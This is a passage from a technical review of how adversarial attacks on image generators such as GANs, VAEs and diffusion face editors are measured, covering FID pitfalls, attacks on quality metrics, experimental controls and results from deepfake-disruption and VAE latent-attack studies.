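FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

If the feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the real images, and mean 11 and standard deviation 4 in the generated ones, the FID is 1 + 4 = 5. A lower FID is better.

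The FID does not depend on which input produced which output. Suppose an attack on a face-editing GAN swaps the outputs among the inputs, so that each photograph returns the edited portrait of a different person. Every output is wrong, but the set of outputs is the same, so the FID does not change. In general, a model that returns perfect pictures of the wrong subjects keeps a good FID as long as those pictures are as varied as the correct ones. If the attack steers every input to one target image, the outputs lose their variety and the FID rises.

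FID can also miss differences between the two sets it compares. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) draw two distinct pentagons of points with the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0. They also show that FID depends on the number of images. Measured against the full ImageNet training set, 10,000 real ImageNet photographs have an FID of 4.13, and 50,000 have an FID of 0.85. An experimenter who scored 50,000 clean outputs and 10,000 attacked ones against the same reference set could therefore see FID rise by several points even if the attack had no effect.

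FID can rise even when individual images improve. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that using more sampling steps in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised a score for individual image quality but worsened the FID against the COCO photograph collection. Two-thirds of the increase in FID lay along a single direction in feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. An attack could likewise raise the FID by changing the composition of the images.

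The inception score (IS) uses the classifier's predictions and needs no reference images:

IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

Here p(y|x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and p(y) is their average over the set. The score is high when Inception assigns a high probability to one class for each image and the predicted classes vary across the set. It too does not compare the images with what the model should have returned.

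No-reference scores can be computed from a single image. NIQE and BRISQUE measure how far the image departs from the statistics of natural images, and IL-NIQE makes a similar comparison patch by patch with additional features such as colour. Lower values are better. These scores can detect noise and smearing, but not a realistic image of the wrong subject. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports them for images built to fool classifiers. NIQE ranged from 4.90 to 5.74 across the attack settings, compared with 5.64 for clean images, so some attacked sets scored better than the clean set.

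### Attacks on the score itself

FID, the inception score and LPIPS all rely on neural networks, which an attacker can mislead. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) did this without a generator by using 100 steps of PGD to perturb real images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

One attack raises the FID by moving each image's Inception features as far as possible from their original position. It starts from a random point because the gradient is zero at the clean image. Another lowers the inception score by making Inception less certain of its predictions. Two further attacks improve the scores, starting from random pixels with no limit on the perturbation. The one for FID adjusts the pixels until their features resemble those of a real photograph, and the one for inception score adjusts them until Inception recognizes a randomly chosen class.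 The resulting images still look like noise to a person.

| Images | CIFAR-10: FID | CIFAR-10: IS | ImageNet: FID | ImageNet: IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0 | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 |
| Perturbed, ε = 0.005 | 142.45 | 2.62 | 3,013.33 | 3.08 |
| Perturbed, ε = 0.01 | 473.19 | 2.50 | 7,929.01 | 2.88 |
| Noise optimized to score well | 9.94 | 94.87 | 1.05 | 136.82 |

On ImageNet, an imperceptible perturbation raised the FID from 0 to almost 8,000, while images that depicted nothing had an FID of 1.05. An attack can therefore distort the FID without visibly damaging the images. In experiments on generators, this risk is greatest when the attacker's loss is computed through Inception or a similar network. The attack may then make the generator produce good images with misleading features, and a large rise in FID would be weak evidence that the generator's output had degraded.

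Alfarra and colleagues' test of StyleGANv2, a GAN that generates faces, shows that FID does not always match visible damage. They changed the model's latent vectors to push the features of each generated face away from those of a real photograph. They ran the attack with and without truncation, which pulls latent vectors toward their average and makes the faces cleaner but less varied. Without truncation, the FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68 and the faces had obvious artifacts. With truncation, it rose from 21.81 to 34.10, yet the faces still looked good. The truncated faces had a worse FID even before the attack, despite having fewer artifacts, because FID also measures variety, which truncation reduces.

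As a remedy, Alfarra and colleagues proposed R-FID, which replaces Inception with an adversarially trained copy. With the more robust of two versions, the perturbation of 0.01 on ImageNet produced a score of 4.5 instead of 7,929. They also tried to optimize noise images against R-FID, and the best score they reached was 340. R-FID still responds to visible damage, rising from about 17 to 198 as they added more random noise to ImageNet photographs.

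### Replacements for Inception features

Inception's features also match human judgment poorly. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 participants to tell real images from generated ones. The generated images came from 41 models, including GANs, VAEs, transformers and diffusion models. People generally found the diffusion models' images most realistic, but FID often ranked GANs higher. When researchers compare architectures, the clean score from which they measure damage may therefore already favour one family.

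Stein and colleagues recommend computing the Fréchet distance with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied image collection. In their tests, it agreed far better with the participants. *Anomaly Score*, which proposes a rival metric, reports a less favourable result. It pools generated images from three datasets and correlates each score with the rate at which people mistook the images for real ones. A good score should have a correlation near −1. FID reached −0.71 with Inception but only −0.54 with DINOv2. However, *Anomaly Score* acknowledges that Inception does badly on ImageNet, and a pooled correlation may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

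Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) show in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that a very low FID can be weak evidence of image quality. They trained generators to minimize FID directly and reached 0.72 on ImageNet, lower than the 1.68 of real photographs held back from training. People still preferred real photographs to the output of the strongest generator in the study. They propose computing the Fréchet distance with six networks, dividing each distance by its value for real photographs, and averaging the results. Real photographs then score 1 by definition, and a generator with an FID of 0.77 scores 1.89.

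Vashist and colleagues do not use means and covariances. Their Chamfer distance combines the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, which measures realism, with the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one, which measures coverage. They tested it on 5,000 photographs by encoding them with a VAE, adding random noise to the latent vectors and decoding the result. As the noise increased, the realism part rose from 31.38 to 34.96. Precision, an older measure of the share of generated images that lie within a set neighbourhood of a real one, stayed at 1.00 even though the damage was visible. The Chamfer distance does not depend on which input led to which output, so it would not detect the swapped portraits.

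Newer features are no harder to attack. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested similarity measures on image triplets for which people had chosen which of two pictures was more like a third. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, agreed with people 90.2% of the time. Perturbing the third picture by at most 4/255 per pixel reduced agreement to 1.1%. For a version of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, agreement fell from 81.7% to zero. After adversarial training, DINO agreed with people 90.9% of the time on clean images and 72.2% under attack. Adversarial training therefore seems to matter more than the choice of network when the similarity measure may be attacked.

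### When the difference and the percentage disagree

Two models rarely start from the same clean score. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Clean FID | Attacked FID | Difference | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 15 | +10 | +200% |
| Model B | 40 | 52 | +12 | +30% |

Model A is less robust when measured by the percentage increase in FID, but model B is less robust when measured by the absolute increase. For image quality alone, A is still the better choice, because its attacked outputs have a better FID than B's clean ones. The ranking by absolute increase also depends on the scale used, because FID is a squared distance. The square root of FID rises by 1.64 for A and 0.89 for B, which makes A the less robust model again.

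The one-feature formula shows why the starting point matters so much. Suppose the real images have mean 0, all the spreads are equal, and an attack shifts the mean of a model's outputs by 1. If the model starts at mean 0, its FID rises from 0 to 1. If it starts at mean 2, its FID rises from 4 to 9 when the shift is away from the real images, but falls from 4 to 1 when the shift is towards them, so the attack seems to improve the model. In all three cases, the FID between the model's clean and attacked outputs is 1. Reporting this figure as well, with equally large sets, removes much of the ambiguity.

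The same conflict affects Alfarra and colleagues' case for R-FID. They cite its smaller relative rise under latent attacks as evidence of robustness. For StyleGANv2 without truncation, FID rose twelvefold, from 2.65 to 31.68, while R-FID rose by 43%, from 113.8 to 162.8. In points, however, R-FID rose more, by 49 compared with 29. Because the two scores have different scales, neither comparison is strong evidence. The pixel attacks are better evidence because both scores start at zero.

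### Controls

A score for attacked outputs needs to be compared with the score for clean outputs. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) reports an SSIM of 0.55 for a VAE's reconstructions of attacked images and lists the scores for clean reconstructions in the same table. *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations* (2023) also reports both clean and attacked scores, for 24 photographs. Without the clean scores, a VAE that blurs every face would seem vulnerable to attack, because its reconstructions differ from the source even without an attack.

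The second control is random noise of the same size, which separates the effect of the attacker's search from the model's sensitivity to any disturbance. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* shows reconstructions under random noise next to the clean and attacked ones. For an output pixel that adds up n inputs with weights of equal size, the attack's squared error is n times the average for random noise of ±ε per input. The gap may be smaller in real generators. If the attack does hardly more damage than noise, either the search has failed or any disturbance of that size damages the model's output badly.

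The random noise that an attack is compared with should move each pixel by the full ε, up or down at random. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only a third of the mean squared size, which makes the attack look stronger by comparison. For a latent vector, the equivalent is a random displacement of the same length as the attack's. A VAE that samples its latent vector also gives slightly different outputs for the same clean image, and an attack should change the output by more than the distance between two such outputs.

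The third control is how much the model alters its input at all. A model that simply returned the source photograph would pass the perturbation on unchanged and seem very robust, though it would be useless as an editor. A heavy editor has the opposite problem, because it may change a person's identity without any attack. Baek and colleagues correct for this with a calibrated identity ratio:

1 − d(x, G(x)) / d(x, G(x′))

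where x is the source photograph, x′ the perturbed one, and d the distance between two faces according to a recognition network. Suppose the attacked output is at distance 0.4 from the source. If the clean output was already at 0.3, the ratio is 0.25, and if it was at 0.1, the ratio is 0.75. The ratio has a blind spot of its own. If an attack stops the edit and the generator returns nearly the original face, the ratio turns negative, as if the attack had backfired, although the person who wanted the edit did not get it.

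## GAN generators under attack

Most later work on disrupting face editors builds on an experiment by Ruiz and colleagues, who attacked four image-to-image GANs with white-box access. At about the same time, *Disrupting Image Translation Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (Yeh, 2020) used PGD against two of the same architectures, CycleGAN and pix2pixHD.

### Four image-to-image GANs

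Ruiz and colleagues tested StarGAN on 50 portraits with five edits each (three hair colours, gender and age), and GANimation on 50 portraits with 80 facial muscle movements each. They also tested pix2pixHD on turning 50 maps of labelled regions into street scenes, and CycleGAN on turning 100 images of zebras into horses and 100 photographs into imitation Monets. I-FGSM and PGD took 20 steps within a budget of ε = 0.05, and an output counted as disrupted if its "L2" distance from the clean output was at least 0.05.

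That "L2" is a mean squared error. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the mean absolute error, yet the reported L2 often is (for GANimation under FGSM, it is 0.017 and the mean absolute error is 0.090). Baek and colleagues also define the threshold as a mean squared error. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as the size of the errors suggests, the threshold corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.22, or about 29 of the 255 levels in an image file. The attack can change each pixel value by only about 6 levels, so a generator counts as disrupted only if it amplifies the perturbation about 4.5 times. A generator that returned the attacked photograph unchanged would score at most 0.0025, a twentieth of the threshold.

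The last column of this table gives the amplification under PGD, which is the square root of the mean squared error divided by ε.

| Generator and task | FGSM: disrupted | FGSM: error | PGD: disrupted | PGD: error | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, portraits | 100% | 0.332 | 100% | 1.479 | 24× |
| pix2pixHD, street scenes | 96% | 0.118 | 100% | 1.084 | 21× |
| CycleGAN, Monet | 22% | 0.039 | 100% | 0.898 | 19× |
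| CycleGAN, horses | 21% | 0.040 | 100% | 0.253 | 10× |
| GANimation, portraits | 0% | 0.017 | 30.4% | 0.044 | 4× |
| GANimation, ε = 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.024 | 83.7% | 0.077 | 3× |

FGSM disrupted about one in five CycleGAN outputs, while PGD disrupted all of them with the same perturbation budget. Testing with FGSM alone would have made CycleGAN look fairly robust.

The GANs also differ greatly from one another. Under the same PGD attack, StarGAN's average error was 34 times GANimation's. A comparison of one GAN with one VAE could therefore rank either one as more robust, depending on which GAN is used. Some of this variation doesn't show in the success rate, which was 100% for both CycleGAN tasks even though the error on the Monets was more than three times the error on the horses.

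The attacker's choice of loss matters too. With I-FGSM on StarGAN, pushing the output away from the clean output gave an error of 1.574. Pulling it towards a white image gave 0.694, towards random noise 0.532 and towards a black image 0.335. Ruiz and colleagues also adapted Kos and colleagues' VAE latent attack to each of 11 internal layers of StarGAN. Attacking the most vulnerable layer gave an error of 0.817, compared with 1.365 for attacking the output, so testing only the internal layers would have made StarGAN look more robust than it is.

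### Why GANimation is harder to disrupt

GANimation's design offers an obvious explanation. As Pumarola, Agudo and colleagues (2018) describe in *GANimation*, the network does not paint the whole output. It computes a new colour image C and a mask A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and blends C with the input photograph I:

output = (1 − A) · C + A · I

Where A is 1, the model copies the input pixel, so there should be less for an attacker to spoil. To test this, let A′ and C′ be the mask and colours that the network computes from the attacked photograph I + η. The output then changes by

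(1 − A′)(C′ − C) + A′η + (A′ − A)(I − C)

The first term is damage to the new colours, which shows only where the mask lets it through. The second is the perturbation itself, at most 0.05 per pixel. The third comes from changes in the mask. The mask gives the background some protection, and would keep it safe if it stayed at 1 there. But the network computes the mask from the attacked photograph, so an attacker can try to lower it over the background and expose the colours underneath.

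Other experiments suggest that masks limit the area of the damage more than its severity. *MagDR* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes damage to part of the picture for GANimation and to the whole picture for CycleGAN. *CMUA-Watermark* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack on AGGAN, another face editor with a mask. It scored only the pixels that the clean edit changes substantially, because averaging over unchanged pixels dilutes the damage. On that measure, the attack disrupted 99.88% of AGGAN's outputs, compared with 100% for StarGAN and 87.08% for AttGAN, which has no mask and adds the requested attribute to its latent code. By FID, which covers the whole picture, AGGAN was damaged least, at 51 against 65 for AttGAN and 201 for StarGAN.

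Much of GANimation's low error could come from averaging over pixels the model barely edits. If the attack damaged the edited region as badly as it damaged StarGAN's outputs, that region would need to cover only about 3% of the picture to produce GANimation's average of 0.044. Measuring the error on the edited pixels alone would show how much the mask protects, but neither Ruiz and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues did this.

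GANimation's resistance is also partly due to the small number of attack steps. In a separate experiment with the same budget and step size, Ruiz and colleagues ran PGD for 80 steps instead of 20, and the share of disrupted outputs rose from 30.4% to 68.7%. The result at ε = 0.1 probably understates the damage for the same reason, since a pixel that starts at the wrong end of the 0.2 range may need all 20 steps of 0.01 to cross it. I-FGSM starts from the middle of the range, and it disrupted 93.9% of the outputs, compared with 83.7% for PGD. Small differences in error have a large effect on these percentages because GANimation's average error is just below the disruption threshold.

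That threshold is also a problem for GANimation because its clean edits differ from the source photograph by a mean squared error of only 0.0215. An attack that cancelled the edit and returned the original photograph would therefore count as a failure, even though it would give the person in the photograph what they wanted. Ruiz and colleagues tried this attack too, with 80 steps of I-FGSM, and reduced the difference between input and output to 0.00005. By these measures, GANimation's edits are easy to cancel, although its output is hard to distort. An attack can cancel an edit by pushing the mask to 1 everywhere, which returns the input exactly. Pumarola and colleagues had to penalise large mask values in training because the mask otherwise tends to drift towards 1.

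### When the attacker does not know the edit

Someone protecting a photograph from an image editor seldom knows in advance which edit will be requested. Ruiz and colleagues therefore seek a perturbation that damages the editor's output on average over all possible edits, and they compare two ways of finding one. The joint method adds up the losses for every edit at each step, so with K possible edits, each step requires K passes through the generator. The iterative method uses the gradient for one edit per step, cycling through the edits, so each step requires only one pass.

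On GANimation, with 80 steps of PGD, a perturbation computed for the wrong muscle movement disrupted 45.7% of outputs. The joint method raised this to 53.8% and the iterative method to 75.6%, which is higher than the 68.7% disrupted by the attack that knew the right movement. An attacker who knows the movement could use the same perturbation as the iterative method, so PGD must not have found the worst-case perturbation even after 80 steps, and GANimation is less robust than any of these figures suggest.

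*LEAT* (2023) avoids the problem by attacking the latent code instead of the finished edit. This suits AttGAN better than StarGAN. As Zheng, Wang and Guo (2026) explain in *Adaptive Equilibrium*, AttGAN's encoder never receives the attribute, so its latent code is the same for every edit. StarGAN attaches the attribute to the photograph at the first layer, so it affects every later layer.

### Adversarial training of a GAN

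Ruiz and colleagues were also the first to try adversarial training on an image-to-image GAN. A classifier needs only perturbed images and their correct labels. In a GAN there are two networks to train and several places to put the perturbation. The simpler version perturbs the photographs that go into the generator and leaves the discriminator's inputs clean. The fuller version, G+D, also perturbs the real and generated images that the discriminator receives:

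E[log D(x + η₁)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + η₂, c) + η₃))]

They trained StarGAN both ways for 50,000 iterations, using 10-step PGD with ε = 0.1 to make the perturbations. They then attacked the trained models with ε = 0.05, and also tried blurring each photograph before editing it. The attacker knew about the blur and computed gradients through it.

| Defence | FGSM: disrupted | 10-step PGD: disrupted | PGD: error |
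|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.981 |
| Blur | 37.6% | 89.2% | 0.133 |
| Generator training | 15.6% | 95.2% | 0.186 |
| G+D training | 17.2% | 87.6% | 0.136 |
| Generator training and blur | 21.6% | 61.2% | 0.099 |
| G+D training and blur | 10.4% | 37.2% | 0.062 |

G+D training reduced the average error under PGD sevenfold, yet 87.6% of outputs still crossed the disruption threshold. FGSM disrupted only 17.2%, so testing with FGSM alone would again have greatly overstated the model's robustness. The architecture was the same in these runs, so much of StarGAN's fragility depends on how it was trained, although this does not show that unstable training caused it.

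The experiment covers only one GAN, and an attack longer than 10 steps might do more damage. Ruiz and colleagues report no score for the defended models' clean edits. Part of the gain might come from the models editing less, so the figures alone are not enough to establish that the defence is worth having.

Blur is a better defence when the attacker doesn't expect it. A perturbation computed for an unblurred photograph can lose its effect after a mild blur that hardly harms the edit. Ruiz and colleagues countered this by cycling through several types and strengths of blur during the attack. This worked about as well as averaging over all the blurs at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), and was faster by a factor of roughly the number of blurs. The weakness persists in newer work. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025)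 reports that box blur defeats a plain PGD perturbation against face swapping, and examines 30 such transformations.

Chen and colleagues defend the editor by repairing its input. Their program checks the output for damage outside the region that the edit should affect, and for large changes when it processes the photograph slightly differently. If it detects an attack, it tries a series of image-restoration steps and keeps those that remove the signs of damage. Against PGD attackers who did not know about the defence, its F1 score (which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) was 0.95 to 1.00 on CycleGAN, StarGAN and GANimation. The repaired outputs had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.88 with the clean ones, compared with 0.82 for simple JPEG compression and 0.69 for Ruiz and colleagues' adversarial training with blur. Detection got worse when the attacker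 knew the method and ran more steps. Chen and colleagues attribute their success to the easily recognised, meaningless patterns that these attacks produce. An attack that left a natural-looking picture of the wrong kind would be harder to detect.

### Face editors in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 attack needed a new optimization for every photograph and every model. Newer attacks compute one perturbation in advance and add it to any portrait. Zheng and colleagues use 128 training portraits and the same nominal budget, ε = 0.05, to attack StarGAN, AGGAN, AttGAN and HiSD, an editor that inserts a style code deep inside its generator. A plain average of the four losses favours the models easiest to disrupt, so they instead track the damage to each model and give the most weight to the least damaged. This raised the success rate on HiSD from 92.10% to 99.85%, and on AttGAN from 97.01% to 99.65%. Like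 Huang and colleagues, they score only the edited pixels, so these rates are not comparable with the 2020 rates.

Such a perturbation is universal across photographs, but much less so across models. Zheng and colleagues also computed it without one of the four models, or on StarGAN alone, and then tested it on all of them:

| Models used to compute the perturbation | StarGAN | AGGAN | AttGAN | HiSD |
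|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100% | 100% | 99.65% | 99.85% |
| All except StarGAN | 100% | 100% | 99.88% | 98.07% |
| All except AGGAN | 100% | 99.82% | 99.26% | 93.35% |
| All except AttGAN | 100% | 100% | 4.03% | 99.99% |
| All except HiSD | 100% | 99.86% | 99.91% | 3.63% |
| StarGAN alone | 100% | 99.99% | 0.08% | 2.91% |

StarGAN and AGGAN have closely related generators, and a perturbation made for one works on the other. AttGAN and HiSD are almost unaffected unless the attacker has their gradients. Their near-perfect scores against transferred perturbations are weak evidence of robustness, since both fail almost every time under white-box attack. Comparing architectures using transferred perturbations would mostly measure how closely each model resembles the one used to compute the attack. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial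 Manipulations* (2026) finds that research on black-box attacks of this kind is relatively limited.

Baek and colleagues benchmarked a wider range of generators. By the 2020 threshold, PGD disrupted every output of StarGAN and of two newer GAN-based editors, StyleCLIP and pSp-mix, but only 33% of outputs from SimSwap, which puts one person's face on another's picture. Yet the attack interfered with identity slightly more on SimSwap than on StarGAN, with calibrated identity ratios of 0.44 and 0.38. SimSwap's output stayed close, pixel by pixel, to the output without the attack, but the face resembled the source person less.

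PGD did much less damage to some diffusion models. On DiffAE, the mean squared error under PGD fell from 0.120 with 10 sampling steps to 0.019 with 200. Baek and colleagues conclude that repeated denoising removes the perturbation, but vanishing gradients, which Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found in DiffAE, could produce the same pattern. DiffAE's apparent resistance to PGD does not extend to every attack. NullSwap, which never uses the generator's gradients, achieved an identity ratio of 0.50 on DiffAE, compared with 0.12 for PGD.

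### Attacks on the latent vector

For an unconditional GAN, the perturbation budget has a different meaning because people don't see the latent vector. Different vectors are also supposed to produce different images, so a changed face does not by itself mean the generator has failed.

Suppose the latent vector has 512 entries, a common size, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. Its length will average about √512, or 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and two independent draws will lie about 32 apart. With ε = 0.05 per entry, the attacker can move the vector by at most 0.05 × √512 = 1.1, a small fraction of that distance. If the direction of the move is unrelated to the vector, the length rises only from 22.63 to 22.66, far too little for an operator to notice. With ε = 0.5, the length reaches 25.3, nearly four standard deviations above average. A length check could catch this,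 but the attacker can shrink the vector back to 22.6 and keep most of the change in direction. A cap on the change to each entry is therefore a poor guide to whether the vector is plausible. Pasquini and colleagues' penalty addresses plausibility directly.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, look for a large change to the input that leaves the output almost the same, which is the reverse of the usual attack. The name comes from statistics, where a Type I error is a false alarm and a Type II error is a miss. Under this scheme, FGSM and PGD are Type II attacks.

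For GANs they use StyleGAN, which first converts the Gaussian vector z into an intermediate vector w and then produces a face from w. Starting from an original w₀, they minimise

mean|G(w) − G(w₀)| + λ · max(0, d − mean|w − w₀|)

The first term keeps the two faces alike, and the second penalises any w closer to w₀ than a chosen distance d. The weight λ starts high, so the search first moves to a completely different face. As λ falls, the first term makes the face resemble the original again, while w stays far from w₀. The final faces had an average similarity of 0.923 according to the face-recognition network InsightFace, which classifies anything above 0.6 as the same person.

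How far w moved is less clear. Sun and colleagues report a deviation above 150% in their discussion but an average of 0.188 in their table. They also attack w directly, and a user who controls only z may be unable to produce the same w. The result shows that StyleGAN's image-making network gives nearly the same face for quite different codes, but not that a website visitor could exploit this.

The same attack on a VAE changes the source image instead. For handwritten digits, the attacked inputs differed from the originals by a root-mean-square distance of 0.611 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many looked like noise. Their reconstructions differed from those of the originals by only 0.059, less than the VAE's ordinary reconstruction error of 0.099. For portraits, the figures were 0.308 for the inputs and 0.029 for the outputs. Someone who receives only the decoded picture could not tell that the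 sender had encoded noise. FGSM and PGD cannot reveal this weakness, and even a generator that ignored its input would pass both tests.

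## VAEs under attack

Two people who share a VAE can save bandwidth by sending latent vectors instead of images. The sender runs the encoder and the receiver runs the decoder. Kos and colleagues imagine an attacker who has a copy of the VAE but cannot alter the latent vectors in transit. The attacker puts a doctored picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender sees a kitten, encodes the picture and sends the latent vector, which the receiver's decoder turns into a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. A surveillance system that stores video as latent vectors has the same weakness, since anyone who analyses the video later sees only the decoded frames.

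### Three ways to change the decoded picture

To make such a picture, Kos and colleagues start from a source image x and search for an altered image x* that minimizes

λ · ‖x* − x‖₂ + attack loss

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the weight λ determines how much that matters. There is no fixed budget ε, so the search determines the size of the perturbation. Each attack uses a different attack loss. In the formulas below, E is the encoder, D is the decoder and x_t is a target image.

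The classifier attack needs a classifier C, which the attacker trains to recognise classes from the finished VAE's latent vectors. If t is the target class, the loss is

cross-entropy(C(E(x*)), t)

This is the familiar problem of fooling a classifier, and the decoder plays no part in it.

The reconstruction attack adapts the VAE's own training loss:

reconstruction error(D(E(x*)), D(E(x_t))) + KL(q(z|x*) ‖ p(z))

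The first term, which compares the reconstruction with the input during training, here compares it with the target image's reconstruction. The second term still penalizes divergence of the latent distribution q from the prior p.

The latent attack compares only the latent vectors:

‖E(x*) − E(x_t)‖₂

If the two latent vectors match, the decoder produces the same picture from both, so the search doesn't need to run the decoder. An attacker without a suitable target image can average the latent vectors of several images, for example to get a digit with thinner strokes.

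Kos and colleagues ran the attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity portraits (CelebA). Most of their results are for the VAE-GAN, whose reconstructions are sharper than the plain VAE's. They passed the mean μ to the decoder instead of a random sample, and report that sampling usually made little visible difference. The table gives the average size of the perturbation, as a Euclidean length and as a root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel value, and the time needed to attack 1,000 images.

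| Attack | MNIST: length | MNIST: RMS | MNIST: time | SVHN: length | SVHN: RMS | SVHN: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 0.120 | 277 s | 1.77 | 0.032 | 274 s |
| Reconstruction | 3.68 | 0.131 | 734 s | 2.36 | 0.043 | 895 s |
| Latent | 2.96 | 0.105 | 236 s | 2.80 | 0.051 | 242 s |

These perturbations are large by the standards of classifier attacks. Even the smallest on MNIST, 0.105, is about 27 of the 255 levels in an image file, whereas a change of one level made a classifier label the panda a gibbon. The sizes also depend on λ, which was 0.001 for the classifier attack on MNIST and 1 for the other two.

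### Fooling the classifier but not the decoder

An attacked latent vector may fool a classifier without decoding to the wrong picture. To score the picture, Kos and colleagues decode the attacked vector, re-encode the result and classify the new vector. They report one success rate that counts every reconstruction classified as something other than the source class, and a stricter one that counts only those classified as the target class.

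On MNIST, the classifier attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and to 2% for the other, but the decoder often still drew the original digit. When the attack tried to turn 1s into 3s, all but 1.6% of the reconstructions still counted as 1s. When the target was 4, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most looked like 5s. Kos and colleagues suggest that the classifier is sometimes confident about latent vectors far from the training data, from which the decoder cannot make a plausible picture. The latent attack, aimed at the average vector of the target class, turned every 1 into a 3 and 54% to 100% of each of the other digits into a 4.

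On SVHN, the latent attack did far better than the reconstruction attack. With a zero as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 for the reconstruction attack. The automatic scores were lower but also favored the latent attack, which produced a zero in 48% to 71% of cases, depending on the source digit, compared with 0% to 6% for the reconstruction attack. Both attacks used λ = 10, but their losses have different scales, so the same λ does not strike the same balance. The latent attack also changed the images about 19% more, which probably explains only a little of the gap, but a comparison at equal perturbation size would be cleaner.

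The ranking is different on the other two datasets. On MNIST, the latent and reconstruction attacks worked about equally well. In one comparison, their success rates match to the hundredth of a percent for all 90 pairs of digits. Kos and colleagues say this is expected because the target images are the same, but two different losses are unlikely to match so exactly, and one table may be a copy of the other. On CelebA, the reconstruction attack worked better than the latent attack, with a slightly smaller perturbation (8.98 against 9.78). A VAE that resists one of these attacks may therefore fail against another.

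### FGSM against long searches

Kos and colleagues also began with FGSM but concentrated on the long search because it worked much better. Their appendix shows an untargeted FGSM attack on the reconstruction loss for 100 handwritten digits. None of the plain VAE's reconstructions changed class, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did, with a 6 becoming a 0 and a 9 becoming a 4. The difference in aim does not explain FGSM's failure, because the long searches had the harder task of producing a particular digit. As with CycleGAN, testing with FGSM alone would have made the models look far more robust than they are.

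An untargeted latent attack, which tries to move the latent vector as far as possible from its original position, usually failed. The latent distance can grow without limit and soon outweighs the penalty on the perturbation, so the altered image no longer resembles the source. PGD avoids this problem because it keeps the perturbation within a fixed bound.

### Are autoencoders harder to attack than classifiers?

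Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers. They too matched the latent code of a target image, but measured the mismatch with the KL divergence instead of the Euclidean distance. They ran the attack on 25 pairs of images from each of MNIST and SVHN, with 100 different weights on the size of the perturbation. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions practically unchanged, and the attack had to distort the input heavily to come very close to the target. Between these extremes, similarity to the target increased nearly linearly with distortion.

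A classifier seems to behave differently from an autoencoder, because its predicted probabilities change suddenly at some level of distortion. Tabacof and colleagues found that much of this difference comes from the classifier's last step, which converts its raw scores (logits) into probabilities. The logits themselves also changed roughly in proportion to the distortion. With two classes, the probability rises from 2% to 98% as the logit rises steadily from −4 to 4, and nearly four-fifths of that increase occurs between −2 and 2. An attack on a classifier only has to push the logit past the middle of this range, whereas an attack on an autoencoder has to change a whole picture and can partly succeed by changing it halfway.

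The two attacks also have different goals. Replacing one picture with another of the attacker's choice is a stricter goal than flipping a label, and a VAE that resists the attack may still produce a ruined picture. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attack meant to make a portrait of the actor Hugh Jackman decode as the editor Anna Wintour. A standard VAE's output looks substantially like Wintour. With one form of extra regularization, the output resembles neither person, so the targeted attack fails but the reconstruction is still wrong.

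Some attacks were also weaker than they could have been. Tabacof and colleagues attacked the output directly but only blurred it. Kos and colleagues believe this attack was similar to their own reconstruction attack, which succeeded on MNIST and CelebA. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that replacing a VAE's output with a chosen picture takes a larger perturbation than changing a classifier's label.

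### DRAW and the choice of attack

*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) compares simple VAEs with DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up an image over several steps and has an attention mechanism that lets it work on a small window of the image at each step.

They needed a score that did not require a threshold for success, so they ran each attack with 51 different weights on the size of the perturbation and plotted the results. The horizontal axis shows how far the input moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for the full distance between the source and target images. The vertical axis shows how far the output remained from the target, from 1 for the clean reconstruction to 0 for the model's own reconstruction of the target. The score is the area under the curve, multiplied by 100, so a higher score means more resistance. For example, if the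 curve falls in a straight line and reaches 0 when the input has moved halfway, the area is 0.25 and the score is 25.

This table shows their averages over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. The last column gives the lower of the two scores, because an attacker can choose either attack.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 | 25 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 | 27 |
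| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 | 19 |
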